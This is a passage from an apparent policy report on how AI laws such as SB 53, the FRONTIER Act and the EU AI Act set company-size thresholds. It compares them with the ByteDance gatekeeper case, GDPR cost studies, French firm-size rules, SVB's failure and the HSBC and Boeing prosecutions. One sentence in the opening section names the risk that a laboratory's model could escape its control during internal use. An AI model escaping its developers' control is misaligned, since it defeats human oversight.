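The same gap affects the middle tier. A laboratory with less than $50 million in revenue over three years would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, so it would not need a published framework, annual audit or licensed verifier. If it never released its models, it would not even have to publish the basic report. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a dangerous model, but might not learn of the danger in time. The bill requires a very large developer's verifier to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but a laboratory in the lowest tier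 has no verifier.

The affiliate rule closes this gap for a laboratory with a rich controlling owner, such as xAI, but not for independent laboratories with outside investors.

King would put a company in the top tier if it passed either test. That would catch the research venture but also put an oil company with one $140 million model in the same tier as Google. I think it would be better to drop the revenue conditions and keep the spending ones. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years can afford a verifier whether or not it has customers, and one that has spent $1 billion can afford an auditor. A laboratory with no sales may have no public users to harm, but thieves could still steal its unreleased model, and the model could escape its control during internal use.

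### Raising the thresholds

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise any of these figures by regulation. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase could not take effect until 180 days after publication.

The bill's instructions for choosing the new figures conflict with this one-way power. The official must set each threshold to cover the developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of inflation, cheaper computing and better algorithms. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar amounts, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the official could not do. King would let the threshold move in either direction and would also cover models that score high enough on government-chosen benchmarks.

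The emergency power covers only frontier models, so an official who raised the compute threshold to spare companies some paperwork would also stop the Secretary from suspending models that fell below it.

### Market value and the ByteDance case

Market value can reflect a laboratory's power before its sales do, but it is the least stable of the three measures. A company can lose a third of its value in a few months while its models, staff and chips stay the same.

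The EU's Digital Markets Act shows how a law can use market value despite this problem. The Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- It had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
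- That service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- It reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

Averaging the value over a year reduces the effect of short swings. A high value alone doesn't trigger the presumption, because the company must also have enough users.

The European Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance's EU revenue was below €7.5 billion in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and TikTok's EU business brought in no more than 5% of the group's worldwide revenue. But the group's market value was far above €75 billion, and TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022. ByteDance argued in court that its market value came mainly from China and was therefore poor evidence of its importance in Europe.

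The General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected the challenge. It reasoned that high EU revenue shows a company already makes money from its users there, while a high market value shows that it could do so in the near future. The law counts worldwide market value regardless of where it comes from, and the court accepted that ByteDance could use value created in China to strengthen its position in Europe. The Commission had also pointed out that a company with such resources can buy innovative competitors. The same reasoning supports counting Aramco's oil money, since the company can spend it on AI at any time.

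The court did agree with ByteDance that the Commission was legally wrong to dismiss the company's low EU revenue as irrelevant, since low revenue might help to rebut the presumption when combined with other evidence. The error did not change the result, because ByteDance's other arguments had failed and its EU revenue and user numbers were both growing fast.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and at the May 2026 hearing it again presented TikTok as a challenger to the big platforms, Courthouse News reported. That argument is the main objection to using market value as a measure of power, since investors may pay a high price for a company that is only beginning to threaten the established ones. The General Court had answered that TikTok was a challenger in 2018 but quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, according to the Court of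 Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024). That answer relies on TikTok's number of users, so it doesn't show that market value alone would have correctly identified the company as powerful.

In October 2026 the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, proposed dismissing the appeal. The opinion covers only part of the case, and the judges do not have to follow it. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, objects that the opinion's reading of the Act reverses the ordinary rule in competition law that the authority has to prove its case. A company that passes the thresholds must present "genuinely compelling" arguments when it first notifies the Commission.

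The test for a developer that contests the AI Act's presumption uses the word "manifestly", like the test in the Digital Markets Act. The judges may well apply a similar standard, in which case few developers would succeed.

The main AI laws already adopted do not use market value as a threshold, and neither do the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's proposed framework. The Digital Markets Act has a €75 billion market-value test, but it can apply to an AI developer only if the company also runs one of the services the Act lists, such as a search engine or cloud computing.

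### Five developers under three tests

The table below applies the company-size tests to five developers. It assumes that each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so that the differences come only from the financial tests. That assumption is safe for Alphabet and OpenAI, but outsiders do not know what Safe Superintelligence has trained, and the best-known models from Mistral and DeepSeek are below the threshold.

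The revenue figures and valuations are from 2025, and California's test uses 2025 revenue during 2026. Alphabet's figures come from its accounts and share price. The others are rounded and come from press reports and funding rounds, so they show only roughly where each company stands.

| Developer | 2025 revenue | Value in 2025 | Upper tier of SB 53 | FRONTIER Act tier | Worth €75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
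| Alphabet (US conglomerate) | About $400 billion | Over $3 trillion | Yes | Very large | Yes |
| OpenAI (US laboratory with large sales) | About $13 billion | $500 billion | Yes | Very large | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence (US laboratory with no product) | None known | $32 billion | No | Lowest | No |
| Mistral (French laboratory) | Under $500 million | €11.7 billion | No | Large if it has spent $1 billion on AI in 36 months, otherwise lowest | No |
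| DeepSeek (Chinese developer of open models) | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Alphabet and OpenAI are so far above every threshold that no plausible error in the figures would change the result. The choice of measure therefore makes little difference for the companies people usually mean when they talk about power in AI.

Safe Superintelligence meets none of the three tests. Spending more would not move it out of the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, and its value would have to nearly triple from its 2025 figure to reach €75 billion. A lower value threshold, such as $10 billion, would cover it. In most laws, a threshold that low would also cover many ordinary companies, but a frontier law applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. California could therefore add "or a market value above $10 billion" to its revenue test without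 affecting many other firms. However, a private company and its investors could adjust the terms of a funding round to stay under the threshold.

Whether Mistral counts as large depends on the measure. It has raised enough money that it might meet the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold while its revenue is still below California's $500 million threshold. If its 2026 revenue exceeded $500 million, California would count it as large from January 2027, provided it had also trained a model above the compute threshold.

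DeepSeek is the hardest to classify, because outsiders cannot apply any of the tests. Its founder controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund, so the affiliate rule would add the fund's revenue to DeepSeek's. An American regulator would have to get these figures from companies in China. Even complete accounts would be a poor measure of DeepSeek's influence, which comes largely from models that other people download and run for free.

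### Power without a large training run

The American tests all leave out powerful companies that do not train frontier models. A chipmaker can decide which developers get scarce chips first. A cloud company can rent computing power to an AI lab and own a large minority stake in it. Either may have more power over AI than Mistral does.

Counting users gives a different picture of power than financial measures do. The EU's Digital Services Act assigns its heaviest duties by number of users, regardless of the owner's finances. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the list of "very large" platforms and search engines includes European companies such as Zalando and Booking.com as well as Google and Meta, and the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026.

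That designation could make OpenAI more likely to face the €75 billion test, because the Digital Markets Act defines a search engine in almost the same words. OpenAI is worth far more than €75 billion, so the presumption would depend mainly on whether ChatGPT had enough users, including business users, in each of the last three years. A user count would still miss Safe Superintelligence, which has no public product, and it would understate DeepSeek's reach, because nobody can count everyone who runs its open models on their own computers.

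## Who pays: evidence on compliance costs by firm size

Legislators add company-size tests to AI laws to keep small firms from paying for rules meant for large ones. Economists have studied how the costs of privacy and labour laws fall on firms of different sizes, with and without exemptions for small firms. Their results help show where the costs of AI laws might fall, though few of the firms they studied resemble OpenAI or Google.

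### One cost for three companies

Suppose a law requires a safety framework, a yearly review and incident reports, and that this work costs $2 million a year whatever the company's size. *SB 53* (2025), a fiscal analysis by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, reports that California's Justice Department expected to spend about that much each year on eight staff and outside consultants to enforce an early version of the bill. A developer might need more or fewer people, but the pattern below would be the same.

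| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $400 billion (about Alphabet's size) | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company pays 20,000 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest does. With one, companies just above the threshold pay the largest share. The exemption also caps that share at the compliance cost divided by the threshold, which here is 0.4%. For a company just above $500 million, compliance would have to cost $25 million a year to reach 5% of revenue.

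An exemption also makes it more expensive to grow past the threshold. If a company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $10 million in extra sales to earn back the $2 million compliance cost. A company that could reach $505 million in sales would therefore make more profit by staying just under $500 million, while one that could reach $600 million would make more by growing.

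### Privacy rules without a size threshold

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, applies to firms of any size and affects more than 20 million of them, according to a presentation by Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Among other things, firms must keep records of how they use personal data, protect it against theft and delete it when people ask.

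Surveys put the cost of compliance at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for the largest. The largest firms pay about 40 times as much, so the cost is not entirely fixed, but their revenue may be 1,000 times as large. Compliance would cost 3.4% of revenue for a smaller firm with revenue of $50 million and 0.14% for a large one with $50 billion.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, measured the GDPR's effect more directly, using records from one of the largest cloud computing companies from 2015 to 2021. They compared about 37,000 firms, some using data centres only in Europe and others only in the United States. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law took effect. Two years later, the European firms were storing about 26% less data than comparable American ones and using 15% less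 computing.

To turn this into a cost, the economists first estimated how firms adjust their mix of data and computing when ordinary prices change. They then calculated the increase in the cost of data that would explain what European firms did after the law took effect. The increase averaged 22% but varied a lot with the number of employees.

| Firms by number of employees | Increase in the cost of data |
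|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 29% |
| Second fifth | 27% |
| Middle fifth | 23% |
| Fourth fifth | 19% |
| Largest fifth | 14% |

These figures count only costs that grow with the amount of data and leave out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer. Even without fixed costs, small firms did about twice as badly as large ones. Large firms may be better at this kind of work, so the advantage of size probably goes beyond spreading a fixed cost over more sales.

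The effect on firms' total costs was much smaller because data is a minor expense for most firms. Production costs rose by an estimated 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. The study excludes multinationals, so it provides no direct evidence about companies like Google.

According to *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), a study funded by the bank Citi, the GDPR reduced small technology companies' profits by almost twice as much as the average firm's. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

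The law also changed which suppliers firms chose. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 leading websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. The gains went mainly to suppliers owned by Facebook and Google. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

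In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones then fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the benefit consumers got from apps fell by about a third in the long run.

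Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study has no control group of comparable apps unaffected by the law. Other changes in the app store in 2018 may explain some of the exits, so the estimate is probably too high. The cloud study uses American firms for comparison, which makes its smaller effects more trustworthy.

The GDPR evidence is most relevant to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which also apply to ordinary businesses of every size and require much of the same work, such as checking data and keeping records. It is partly relevant to the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have no revenue threshold but cover far fewer firms. It is a poor guide to SB 53, whose heavier duties apply to perhaps five to eight companies. At most, it suggests what might happen if California removed the revenue test, and even then only companies that had trained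 a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to comply.

### Firms that stop short of a threshold

France has long had a size threshold that could discourage firms from growing. At 50 employees, a firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012) studied the effects in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using French tax records from 1995 to 2007.

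In most economies, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In the French records, firms instead cluster just below 50 employees, with a gap just above. Beyond the gap, the number falls smoothly again, but there are fewer firms of each size than expected from the pattern among small firms.

The cluster of firms just below 50 workers suggests that some avoid the threshold. The shortfall among larger firms suggests that the cost of the rules rises with each worker, because a purely fixed cost would stop mattering to a firm with well over 50. From the size of the shortfall, the economists estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

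They estimate that the rules reduce large firms' demand for workers, which lowers wages. Small firms gain because they pay the lower wages and are exempt from the rules. Workers lose more than large firms do, even though the rules apply to the firms.

But a policy brief by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found that much of the clustering at 49 employees is misreporting. Tax records use the number of employees each firm declares. When the researchers instead counted employees from payroll records, which are hard to manipulate, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 were especially likely to leave out two.

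Firms risked little by misreporting their number of employees, because nobody punished it and the declared figure was often the only one unions and employees could see. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passed 49. According to Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the threshold may therefore have only a limited effect on growth, and the rules may cost the economy less than earlier studies estimated.

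The evidence for misreporting is strong, since chance errors would not increase exactly where a firm has something to gain, but it does not settle the size of the cost. Garicano and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with payroll data. They attribute this to their estimate depending mainly on the shortfall among larger firms and not on the spike.

The French case suggests a risk for AI laws with thresholds that companies measure themselves. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute, so a company near the threshold of 10^26 operations could fall below it by reading the counting rules narrowly, without training a smaller model. Revenue is harder to understate because auditors, investors and tax authorities check it too.

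Clustering among AI developers would be very hard to detect. The French data include many thousands of firms with around 50 employees, while only a few dozen models are near either compute threshold. Outside estimates of training compute are also too rough to show whether a developer has cut a training run by 5%.

Small developers, at least, have a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold in Europe than in California. In Europe, compliance at $2 million a year would add 14% in the first year alone to the cost of a $14 million training run that just passed the threshold, and the developer could avoid the upper-tier duties by using slightly less computing. In California, a run that passed the threshold would cost ten times as much, and the expensive duties apply only to developers that also pass the revenue test. If any developers hold back, they are most likely to be startups just under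 the European threshold.

### Why mid-sized firms can pay the most

In the arithmetic above, an exemption moves the heaviest burden to mid-sized firms. Researchers have found evidence of this pattern across the American economy. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) rates 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation. It combines these ratings with government data on jobs and wages at 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to compliance.

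Firms spent an average of between 1.34% and 3.33% of their wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly Trebbi, Zhang and their co-author defined it. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. In the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, the share at that peak was about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. If a firm with 500 employees spends 1.5% of its wage bill on compliance, the smallest firms spend about 1.0% and the largest about 1.3%.

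The economists tested three explanations for why compliance costs rise and then fall with firm size. Costs rise at first because small firms are exempt from many rules, and later fall because large firms can hand the work to specialists and spread the cost. The economists found no evidence that inspectors' treatment of firms of different sizes played a sizeable role. Fortune (2024) describes the exemptions as helping small firms enter a market but leaving "a big hill to climb" when they want to expand.

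The study leaves out several costs, including the one-time expense of learning the rules and setting up systems. That expense is probably greatest for new firms, so the smallest may be worse off than the study's figures show. It also leaves out work sent to outside lawyers and accountants. According to the Cato Institute's summary, this work accounts for 3% to 9% of compliance costs in industry surveys of finance and manufacturing, but the share could be larger for a startup with no lawyer.

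These results support the startups' complaint that regulation burdens growing firms more than the largest ones. They weaken the complaint as it applies to the smallest firms, which bear the lightest burden because legislators so often exempt them. In AI, the equivalent of a growing firm is one that trains a very large model and has just passed a company-size threshold, as Mistral might in a few years.

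A compliance cost of $2 million a year would be a small burden under SB 53, at most 0.4% of revenue, because the law's revenue threshold is $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier starts at an average of about $17 million a year in revenue, and the same cost would be 12% of that. But that tier also requires $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and $2 million a year is only 0.6% of that spending. A firm that can raise a billion dollars for research can also raise the money for compliance, so comparing the cost with revenue makes the burden look much heavier than it is.

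### Cost estimates for AI laws

The official estimates for SB 53 mostly concern the state's expenses. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations expected the Justice Department to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. At that time, the bill still included independent audits and had the department receive incident reports. The committee expected planning for a public computing cluster, a separate part of the bill, to cost another $2.5 million.

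If a developer needed eight people to comply, the same number the state needed for oversight, and paid each of them $500,000 a year including overheads, it would spend $4 million a year. That would be 0.8% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.001% for Alphabet. The added cost to large developers is probably smaller, because they were already doing much of this work before the law required it.

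The EU's Code of Practice probably costs more to follow, because it covers model testing and security as well as documentation. If that took ten specialists at $400,000 each, the total would also be $4 million. That is a fifth of revenue for a startup with $20 million in sales, and no exemption would apply to it. The number of specialists is a guess, but even one would cost the startup 2% of its revenue.

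A law that covers the use of AI can cost far more in total, because it applies to many more organisations. The California Senate's appropriations committee estimated that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in areas such as housing, jobs and health care, could cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, StateScoop reported. That is around a hundred times what the Justice Department expected to spend on SB 53, and it excludes costs to private businesses. Taxpayers would bear the agencies' costs, which arise because the agencies use such systems.

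The European Commission made similar estimates for high-risk systems when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, and verification to cost a further €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. It also expected organisations using such a system to spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

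Those averages leave out the most important fixed cost, a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. A six-person company with €1 million in annual revenue would spend 19% to 33% of it on setup. A medical device maker with thousands of staff already has such a system and would only have to adapt it.

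The actual cost should be lower than these estimates, because the final Act differs from the 2021 proposal and the EU recently allowed small firms to use a simpler quality system. The estimates still show that a small company can afford the cost per product, but the procedures it needs before selling its first product may be too expensive.

None of these figures includes the cost of delay. Suppose a new model would bring in a tenth of a company's annual sales, and a legal requirement delays its release by two weeks. A company with $510 million in revenue would lose about $2 million in sales, as much as it spends on paperwork in the first example, and a company with $400 billion in revenue would lose about $1.5 billion. Both would lose the same share of revenue, so delay, unlike the costs above, gives large companies no advantage. SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait for approval, but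 a rule that did, such as a licensing requirement, could cost the largest companies far more than any disclosure law.

### Whether customers and smaller firms pay indirectly

French workers bore much of the cost of rules that applied to their employers. With AI laws, companies could try to pass the cost on to customers. If a company with $500 million in revenue passed on the whole $4 million, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 16 cents, too little for customers to notice. But the company would probably have to absorb most of the cost, because the largest developers compete for the same customers and would have almost nothing to pass on.

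A frontier AI law may have the opposite effect on wages from the French rules. French firms responded to those rules by hiring fewer people, which lowered the wages other firms had to pay. A frontier law requires more specialists who can test models for dangerous abilities. If large developers hire more of them, exempt startups may have to pay more for the few who remain.

Smaller firms could also lose customers. After the GDPR took effect, websites kept the biggest suppliers and dropped others, although the law applied to suppliers of every size. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with a published safety framework and an outside audit. A developer below the revenue threshold would then have to pay for the same framework and audit to win the contract, despite its exemption. This may not have happened under SB 53, but customers' demands could plausibly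 impose the costs of a law on large developers on small ones too.

Businesses that build on a large developer's model may face delays and tighter terms, but they also benefit if the developer has tested the model properly, since a startup with seven employees could not do that work itself. When a law requires the developer to do the testing, one company pays for tests that thousands of customers would otherwise have to repeat or go without.

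## Large banks and other firms treated as too large to punish

Compliance costs are a small burden for a very large company, and no burden at all if the law does not apply to it or nobody enforces the law. Banking has a long history of both. Congress set a size threshold for strict bank supervision in 2010 and raised it fivefold in 2018, and a bank below the new threshold collapsed five years later. Prosecutors have also avoided seeking convictions of some large companies, in at least one case because they feared a conviction would harm everyone who relied on the company.

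### Raising the threshold for strict supervision

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a bank supervisor, to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to hold more capital (shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) and more liquid assets (cash and bonds they can sell quickly), undergo stress tests, and plan how they could be wound down in an orderly way if they failed.

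Mid-sized banks complained that the $50 billion threshold was too low. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise it, arguing that his bank's business was low-risk. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, by 258 votes to 159 in the House and 67 to 31 in the Senate, according to NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*. The law let the Federal Reserve keep applying standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, and in 2019 it chose much lighter standards for most of them.

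SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Its customers were mainly technology companies, and most of their deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit. The bank put the money largely into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March. With about $212 billion in assets, it had never reached the threshold that Congress set in 2018.

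### What the Federal Reserve's review found

The Federal Reserve published a review of the failure seven weeks later. It listed the bank's directors and managers first among the causes. It also blamed its own supervisors, who underestimated the bank's problems and were slow to make it fix the ones they found. The last cause it named was the 2018 law and the way the Federal Reserve had carried it out.

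In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for supervision by large-bank specialists from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. About eight people supervised SVB until 2021, when the number rose to 20. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing quickly.

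The stricter rules also took effect slowly. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in June 2021, but the Federal Reserve would not have given it a stress test until 2024. Under the old rules, the first test would have come in 2020.

The review estimated SVB's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it would lose in a 30-day crisis. The minimum is 100%. Under the full rule, SVB's ratio would have been about 91% in December 2022, a shortfall of $8 billion, and about 83% in February 2023, a shortfall of $14 billion. SVB would have missed the minimum at the end of every month from March 2022 onwards. It would have passed the reduced rule that was due to apply to it in late 2023.

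Restoring the $50 billion threshold would not by itself have brought back the full liquidity rule. The Federal Reserve explains that the rule used to apply to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. It removed the foreign-exposure test in 2019, and SVB would have met that test from 2020. Banks below $250 billion now face the full set of standards only if they have more than $75 billion in cross-border activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. The foreign-exposure test, which few people argued about in Congress, would therefore have mattered more for SVB's liquidity than the $50 billion threshold.

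### Whether the stricter rules would have saved the bank

Another $14 billion in liquid assets would have covered about a third of the withdrawals on 9 March and a tenth of what the bank expected to lose over two days, so the extra cash under the rule could not have stopped the run.

The better argument for the rule is that SVB would have been below the minimum for most of 2022, the year before it failed, and would have had to publish its ratio every quarter. It might then have sold bonds or raised capital while investors still trusted it. The review makes this argument cautiously, concluding that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes this passage. The review also acknowledges that SVB might have kept its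 foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the rule. Critics expect the same behaviour from AI developers near a compute threshold.

The old capital rules would have helped less. They would have made SVB count its paper losses on bonds it might sell, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the required 7%. They would not have counted a loss of about $15 billion on bonds SVB planned to hold to maturity, although that loss was larger than all of its main capital. Earlier stress tests might not have exposed the problem either, because interest rates fell in the Federal Reserve's crisis scenarios in those years.

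*A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, rejects the emphasis on the 2018 law and blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that risk management was the one Dodd-Frank requirement that still applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and that SVB reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023. That requirement evidently did not make SVB manage its risks well.

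An independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure reported its initial findings in September 2026. It attributed the failure to a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not to deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. The findings mostly reassess three earlier government reviews (Campbell 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, still holds the Federal Reserve's board responsible for the conditions that led to the failure.

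The officials behind the two reviews were on opposite sides of the argument before SVB failed. Michael Barr, who led the first review, helped write the Dodd-Frank Act while at the Treasury. Michelle Bowman, who called for the independent review and announced its findings, now leads the Federal Reserve's effort to raise its thresholds.

The two explanations overlap more than either side admits. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management, and it failed before they delivered the agreement. A lower threshold would have done little if supervisors still took that long to act. But supervisors told the first review that they had felt pressure in those years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before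 acting. If so, lightening the rules also made supervisors more hesitant, even with a bank that the remaining rules covered.

The government's response to SVB's failure is the clearest evidence against using $250 billion as a measure of risk. On 12 March 2023 the government protected all of SVB's deposits, including the uninsured ones, because it feared runs on other banks. Congress had decided that banks of SVB's size did not automatically need the strictest rules, yet officials thought its failure could endanger the whole system.

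### Regulators are raising the thresholds again

American regulators are planning further increases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed in December 2025 to apply its heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion (Bloomberg Law's *OCC’s Bank Threshold Change Puts System at Risk, Critics Warn* (2026)). The Federal Reserve is drafting a plan to adjust its fixed dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Bowman argues that a fixed threshold gradually covers more banks as prices and the economy grow, even if those banks are no riskier. Appenzeller makes the same argument about AI laws with the "time bomb" complaint.

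One version of Bowman's plan would link the thresholds to the size of the economy. This would raise them by about 42% and move two banks, Synchrony and Flagstar, below the line for large banks, according to *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, which SVB would still have passed. A March 2026 proposal that draws on SVB's case would make banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count most of the paper losses that SVB could leave out, with a five-year phase-in, according to Orrick (2026).

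Linking a threshold to the economy keeps the number of covered banks fairly steady, but it does not help when a firm grows faster than its supervisors can respond. An SVB director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. AI companies can grow even faster than SVB did. The revenue test in California's SB 53 lags by at most a year, much less than SVB's transition periods, but a developer can train several new models in that time.

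### Arthur Andersen

A company above every threshold can still escape punishment if prosecutors think convicting it would hurt too many other people. The usual example of this harm is Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents. The Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice that June.

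The judge fined Andersen only $500,000. The firm suffered more from securities rules, which bar a convicted firm from auditing public companies, and from the loss of clients, many of whom left before the verdict. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in August 2002. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

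The Justice Department had told prosecutors since 1999 to consider the harm that charging a company would do to innocent people. After Andersen collapsed, they turned much more often to the deferred prosecution agreement, in which they suspend criminal charges if a company pays and reforms. In 2005 they made such a deal with KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, which admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million. Andersen's collapse had made the other big firms harder to punish, because only four remained and a conviction might have left three to audit nearly all large public companies.

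### HSBC and the attorney general's testimony

The case of the British bank HSBC is the strongest evidence that size itself has protected a company. In December 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering at least $881 million through its American business, and that it had handled payments for countries under US sanctions. It paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted an independent monitor for five years. Prosecutors deferred the charges against the bank and dropped them in 2017, and nobody who worked there faced criminal charges over the laundering.

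A conviction for money laundering would have obliged HSBC's American regulator to consider revoking the bank's licence. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, used internal government documents to show that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting HSBC, but Attorney General Eric Holder and other senior officials overruled it because they feared the consequences for the financial system. British officials had warned their American counterparts of the same danger.

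Republican committee staff wrote the report in an election year, and it criticised a Democratic administration. The full committee never adopted it, but according to Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*, no member formally dissented. Its main finding also had support on the political left, where Naylor (2016) repeated it in *House Report Shows Attorney General Holder Overruled His Lead Prosecutor* for the consumer group Public Citizen.

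In March 2013 Holder told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some institutions were so large that it "does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because of the possible effect on the national or even the world economy. Two months later he told a House committee that no bank was too big to jail, but the documents about HSBC fit his first statement much better.

### Boeing

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the US aviation regulator about changes to a flight-control system whose behaviour the pilots did not understand. The criminal case lasted more than five years and ended without a conviction.

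| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The Justice Department charges Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government and signs a three-year deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines |
| January 2024 | A panel blows off a 737 MAX in flight, two days before the agreement's term ends |
| May 2024 | The department tells the court that Boeing broke the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme |
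| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea agreement |
| May 2025 | The department signs a non-prosecution agreement and asks the judge to dismiss the charge |
| November 2025 | The judge dismisses it |
| March 2026 | An appeals court rejects the victims' families' challenge |
| May 2026 | The appeals court refuses to rehear the case |

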